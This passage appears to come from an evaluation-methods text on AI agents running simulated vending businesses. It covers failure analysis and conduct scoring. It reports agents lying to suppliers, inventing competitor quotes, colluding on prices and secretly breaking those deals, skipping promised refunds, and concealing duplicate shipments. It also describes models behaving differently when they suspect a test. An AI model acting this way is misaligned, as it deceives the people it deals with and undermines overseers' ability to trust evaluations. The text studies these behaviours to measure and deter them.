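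These records show that the failures still happen, but not how common they are. Shi and colleagues note this limit in their own examples, which come from Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models. These examples do not show that the strongest models of late 2026 make the same mistakes.

### From a trace to a cause

The *trace*, or transcript, of a year-long run can contain thousands of tool calls, so nobody can read every trace closely. The most memorable episode is also seldom typical. The following procedure starts with a suspicion, such as that an agent wastes money on visits, and tests whether the suspicion is correct and what causes the behavior.

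1. **Define the event so that a program can recognise it.** "Needless visit" is too vague. A workable definition for *AutoVend* is a visit that adds so few units that selling them all would earn less than the 35-yuan fee. If each unit earns 1.40 yuan, the threshold is 25 units. Visits to remove goods that are about to expire should not count, because selling one expired unit costs 1,000 yuan.

2. **Count the events in every run.** The evaluator should also count them for the rule-based program, since even a good strategy may include a few such visits. The count should come with a cost in yuan, because frequent mistakes can be cheap and rare ones fatal.

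3. **Read a random sample.** It should include visits that the program flagged and visits that it did not. The flagged ones show how often the definition is wrong, and the others show what it misses. If a reader checks 60 unflagged visits and finds no needless ones, the true share among unflagged visits is probably below 5 percent. Readers should not know which model they are reading or how much it earned.

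4. **Change one thing and run the test again.** Suppose the sample suggests that the agent reacts to low stock without considering the fee. The evaluator could add one line to the visit tool's reply, giving the fee and the most that the added goods could earn, and ask the agent to confirm. Everything else should stay the same, and both versions need several runs.

Fan and colleagues carried out the counting step for ten kinds of failure. The table shows six of them.

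| Failure | What the program looks for | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated research | The same search with the same inputs | 76 of 90 |
| No bargaining | An honest supplier's first quote accepted without a reduction | 58 of 90 |
| Rising repeat prices | Prices that rise by more than chance would explain | 44 of 88 |
| Returning to a fraudulent supplier | Two or more deals for the same product | 38 of 90 |
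| Slow start | An order cancelled for late shipping in the first 14 days | 21 of 90 |
| Avoidable overdraft | A negative bank balance that money in the wallet would have covered | 10 of 90 |

Repeated searches were the most common failure but did almost no harm. They took an average of 83 simulated minutes per run, a tiny part of the working year. Some were not mistakes, because suppliers close during the year and a second search can show which ones are left. Avoidable overdrafts were much rarer but could contribute to a bankruptcy.

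Counting can also rule out popular explanations. Fan and colleagues found that how often models opened and closed stores did not separate good models from bad ones. Models with fewer kinds of failure did not earn more either. Models that joined more promotions did finish with more money, but this does not show that the promotions were the cause, because a successful shop also has more goods to promote.

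Only the last step of the procedure can establish a cause, and it is easy to change more than intended. The teamwork version of *LIVEMACE* had larger falls in value than the basic version for all four models, but teamwork may not be the cause. The specialist that proposes trades had instructions to offer two to four recommendations in normal conditions and almost never to return an empty list, which could increase risk even without a team. A fair test would give the single agent the same instructions.

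When a simulation can save its state, the evaluator can test a cause with less computation. The evaluator could restart the campus machine's run on the morning of day 126, make 20 copies, and add the extra line about the fee to half of them. If the copies with the line skip the visit much more often, the line works in that situation. The evaluator would then repeat the test on other mornings and in other runs, since one morning may be unusual.

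Full runs are still necessary to find out whether the change is worth making. If needless visits fall and net assets rise, the agent was losing money because it overlooked the fee. If needless visits fall but net assets don't rise, either the visits were a mistake that cost too little to matter, or the agent now leaves its machines empty. If needless visits don't fall, the agent probably had another reason for them, and the evaluator should look for it in the sampled traces.

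## Checking how the money was made

An agent's record can also show whether it earned its money honestly. On day 6 of one *Vending-Bench 2* run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. It told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. Andon Labs found that the agent had asked its own supplier for the $1.00 price and been refused. The lie would save $350 on 1,000 sodas, all of which counts towards the score.

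### Why a market tempts an agent

A coding agent that cheats usually deceives the evaluator. If it copies a published fix, its score is wrong, and an evaluator who notices can throw the score out. An agent that cheats in a market deceives a supplier, a customer or a rival. Its bank balance is still correct, so the scoring program has nothing to flag.

The other parties can't check much of what the agent writes, either. A supplier doesn't see what its competitors charge, and a customer doesn't know whether a refund is on its way. Petersson's slides from a 2026 talk show a case where Claude Opus 4.6 had promised a customer $3.50 but not sent it. In its reasoning, the agent wavered between paying her, pretending to have paid and ignoring her, then turned to the next day's delivery.

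Nobody told the agent to do this, and Petersson said in the talk that Andon Labs had not designed the test to produce misconduct. The company now deliberately builds environments where an agent can gain from misconduct but is never told to commit it, much as people can gain from tax fraud if they aren't caught.

Competition gives agents another incentive to make money improperly. In a hypothetical example, two agents run vending machines side by side, and each pays $1 for a can of cola.

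| Prices | Agent's daily profit | Rival's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2.50 and sell 20 cans | $30 | $30 |
| Agent charges $2.00 and sells 34; rival charges $2.50 and sells 8 | $34 | $12 |
| Both charge $2.00 and sell 22 cans | $22 | $22 |

If the agents agree never to charge less than $2.50, each makes $8 a day more than in a price war, at the customers' expense. An agent that secretly breaks the agreement makes another $4 a day until its rival notices. After a week it has gained an extra $28, which three and a half days of price war would cancel. But near the end of the year the rival has little time to retaliate, so an agent that knows the end date has more reason to cheat on the agreement.

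### Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run their own vending machines at one location under the rules of *Vending-Bench 2*. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each agent on its own balance. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news digest, the agents in the July 2026 games knew their rivals were AIs but not which model ran which machine, because they went by human pseudonyms.

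The agents could also report each other to the management, but nobody ever acted on a complaint. Each one received an automatic reply saying that the report "may or may not be acted upon", according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report.

The instructions can add pressure to make money. When Andon Labs tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's role in Anthropic's safety testing. TechRepublic describes the July agents' goal simply as making more money than the others.

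Those agents were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games. It broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Miranda (2026), in *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir, amenazar*, gives several examples of its conduct:

- It promised Kimi that their agreement would last all year, secretly broke it 12 days later, and took a week to admit it.
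- It sent an email with the subject "Let's stop the price war" (in translation) while planning further cuts on its most profitable products.
- It sold goods wholesale to rivals and offered them bulk discounts if they kept to its retail prices.
- It told a supplier that it had opened a box and found the wrong goods, which it could not have done, and got 72 units free.

Sol repeatedly reported Opus 5 to the management over the wholesale scheme, but according to Vending Times (2026), Sol itself suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

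The count of 11 broken agreements is a poor measure of harm. An agent that makes more agreements has more to break, so the count should be reported with the total number of agreements. Breaking a price-fixing agreement also lowers prices, so an agent that kept one would have harmed customers more. An evaluator should count the price-fixing and the deception of the rival as separate offences.

Sol finished first in the Arena with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 comes from Andon Labs' solo test, although TechRepublic, Miranda and Vending Times all present it as a result of the Arena competition.

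Over six games, Sol also paid its customers $655 in refunds, while Opus 5 paid $8.54. If both faced similar claims, refusing them saved Opus 5 only about $108 a game, or 1.5 percent of its final balance, which suggests that an agent can behave badly even when it gains little.

Two months later, Andon Labs ran four games between newer models. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Claude Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. None colluded, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. But across its solo and Arena runs, Andon Labs found that all three lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it never paid for, and Grok wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments. A model can improve on one kind of misconduct without improving on others.

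### A warning or a game

TechRepublic treats the July runs as a warning to companies that plan to let agents set prices, buy goods or answer customers. In its view, a company that gives an agent a profit target and supervises it weakly creates much the same situation as the Arena.

The opposing view is that Opus 5's moves show how well it played a game but are weak evidence of how it would behave at work. Poker players can bluff without being dishonest people. The solo version's instructions state that the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", and no real customer lost $3.50. In one game, Opus 5 saw no clear penalty for ignoring refund emails and reasoned that doing so would save money and tokens. A player who had worked out the rules might reason the same way.

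The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because other models behaved differently in the same simulation. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it led the solo leaderboard in September. Models also differed in the company's internal business simulations. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Claude Opus 4.8. That gap is suggestive but not conclusive, since two models equally prone to collusion would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

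Opus 5's reasoning about the law also suggests that it did not treat the simulation as just a game. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against such agreements. It then proposed that the rivals divide up the products instead, and reasoned that this would not be an anticompetitive agreement, but US law also forbids competitors to divide a market. An agent that thought the law did not apply in the simulation would have had little reason to look for a version that seemed legal.

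Real deployments give the warning some support. Two agents in the Bottleneck Labs trial sent false invoices to strangers. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected. These cases show that agents can mistreat real people, but they don't show that Opus 5 would.

According to TechFeed, Anthropic had announced in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. That can be true even if the Arena results are typical of the model, because a model can have a low average rate across many tests and still deceive often in the few where lying helps it.

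It is also unclear whether honest agents earn less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 colluded less and earned less than its predecessors, and showed no deception. But Petersson notes that Anthropic had removed part of the model's training that was meant to develop business skills, which could explain the lower earnings.

### Experiments that would separate the two views

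An evaluator could rerun the Arena with the same models and change one condition at a time. The simplest change is to add an instruction that forbids lying to suppliers or agreeing prices with rivals. If Opus 5 then stopped doing these things, the game explanation would be more plausible, and owners would have an easy remedy. If it carried on and hid its conduct, the result would be a much stronger warning. TechRepublic cites a related test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which an explicit instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

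A second version could state only that US law applies in the simulation, without listing what it forbids. This would test whether the agent uses the law it already knows. The reminder might have little effect, because Opus 5 brought up the Sherman Act without one in the July games.

Evaluators could learn more if the management investigated complaints and fined offenders, with a chance of detection that differed between runs. The safest agent would be honest even when that chance was zero. An agent that lies less as the chance rises is weighing the penalty against the gain. That would fit the game explanation, but it would hardly reassure an owner, because real suppliers seldom find out that a rival's quote was invented.

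A test with real stakes would show most directly whether Opus 5 invented quotes because it treated the simulation as a game. Evaluators could put it in charge of office vending machines, let it bargain with real suppliers who have agreed to take part, and check its claims against its records. If it invented quotes as often as it did in the simulation, the game explanation would be wrong.

All these comparisons need more than the usual handful of runs. An evaluator would need just over 20 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in price-fixing from 75 to 33 percent of runs, which is the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

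### When the agent suspects a test

An agent that recognises a simulation may behave differently from one that thinks it has real customers. Petersson's slides quote Fable 5 as reasoning that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". When a test includes such a decision, the model may behave worse in it than it would with real customers.

Suspicion that it is being tested can also make a model look better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task built to tempt models into a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on a single non-business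 task, but the change for Fable 5.2 is large.

Profit scores can also fall when a model recognises that it is being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) summarises Andon Labs' account of Fable 5.2 in *Vending-Bench 2*. The model recognised that it was in a benchmark and recalled from the published paper that every product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it suspected a trap. It placed orders too small to earn a wholesale discount and bargained so weakly that it paid 40 percent more for the same goods. It finished 12th with $9,628, while Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to the model's reluctance to take risks.

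Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and its sister model, Claude Mythos 5.2, are more aware of their situation than its other recent models. In auditing Mythos 5.2, the company examined signals inside the model and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct a conduct score for the effect of awareness.

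Anthropic's published guidelines ask Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and to act "as if the consequences may be real". By that standard, believing that a customer is simulated does not excuse breaking a promise to them. Evaluators can measure how well a model meets this standard by running the same business with and without a line identifying it as a test, then comparing profit and misconduct. They should also change the product names and demand rules, so that remembering the paper helps a model less.

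Petersson proposes saving an agent's history from an actual shop or radio station, cloning the environment at one moment, and simulating what happens next. Andon Labs did this with a real AI-run radio station that had played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request. In 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. With only 25 trials, the two models that always refused could still have a true rate of playing it of up to about 11 percent.

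According to Petersson, agents in these copies show much less suspicion, especially in the first few turns. The method therefore suits a single decision, such as whether to pay a refund, better than a whole year of trading.

### Turning conduct into a score

Every method of scoring conduct depends on an audit of the agent's messages and actions, and the audit needs a strict definition of each offence. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could read when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Some companies don't release their models' reasoning in readable form, so the second test can make a model with readable reasoning look less honest than one without it. Auditors should report how many lies they found by each test.

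Evaluators should also count each agent's opportunities for misconduct. Lies per negotiation, refunds paid per valid claim, and price-fixing offers accepted per offer received are fairer measures than totals, because some agents negotiate more often or meet more dishonest rivals.

An evaluator can then void any run that contains a serious offence. Voiding suits acts that no owner would accept and that a program can recognise reliably, such as billing someone who ordered nothing. A voided run has to count as zero. If the evaluator leaves it out of the average instead, an agent that fixes prices in four of its ten runs is scored on the other six and receives no penalty.

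If fines are charged inside the simulation, the agent can respond to them, as a real company would. For an agent that cares only about money, a fine deters a lie only if the fine times the chance of detection exceeds the gain from lying. A lie that saves $350 and has a one in ten chance of discovery needs a fine of more than $3,500, which is seven times the starting cash in *Vending-Bench 2*.

The third option is to publish a separate conduct score next to the profit. The evaluator then does not have to assign a monetary value to honesty, and buyers can set their own limits.

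The choice of method can decide which agent wins. Suppose three agents each complete ten runs, and each agent's final balance is the same in all of its runs. Agent A ends with $12,000, tells six lies per run and fixes prices in four runs. Agent B ends with $10,500 and tells two lies per run. Agent C ends with $9,500 and never lies or fixes prices. The evaluator subtracts the fines in this table after the runs, so the fines do not affect the agents' behaviour.

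| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance only | **$12,000** | $10,500 | $9,500 |
| Runs with price-fixing count as zero | $7,200 | **$10,500** | $9,500 |
| Fine of $100 per lie | **$11,400** | $10,300 | $9,500 |
| Fine of $400 per lie | $9,600 | **$9,700** | $9,500 |
| Fine of $600 per lie | $8,400 | $9,300 | **$9,500** |

A wins if the fine is below $375, B wins between $375 and $500, and C wins above $500. An evaluator who sets the fine after seeing the results can choose the winner, so the amount has to be public before the test starts.

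Mistakes in the audit matter just as much. If C sends 500 emails in a run and a model judge wrongly flags 1 percent of them, C appears to have told five lies. With a penalty of $400 per lie, its score drops to $7,500 and it comes last. A person should check flagged messages before they affect a score, and should also check a random sample of the others.

Disqualifying every model caught lying to suppliers would change Andon Labs' September ranking. GPT-6 Astra would stay first, but GPT-5.5, which quoted real prices and averaged $7,524, would move ahead of Claude Opus 5, which averaged $11,182.
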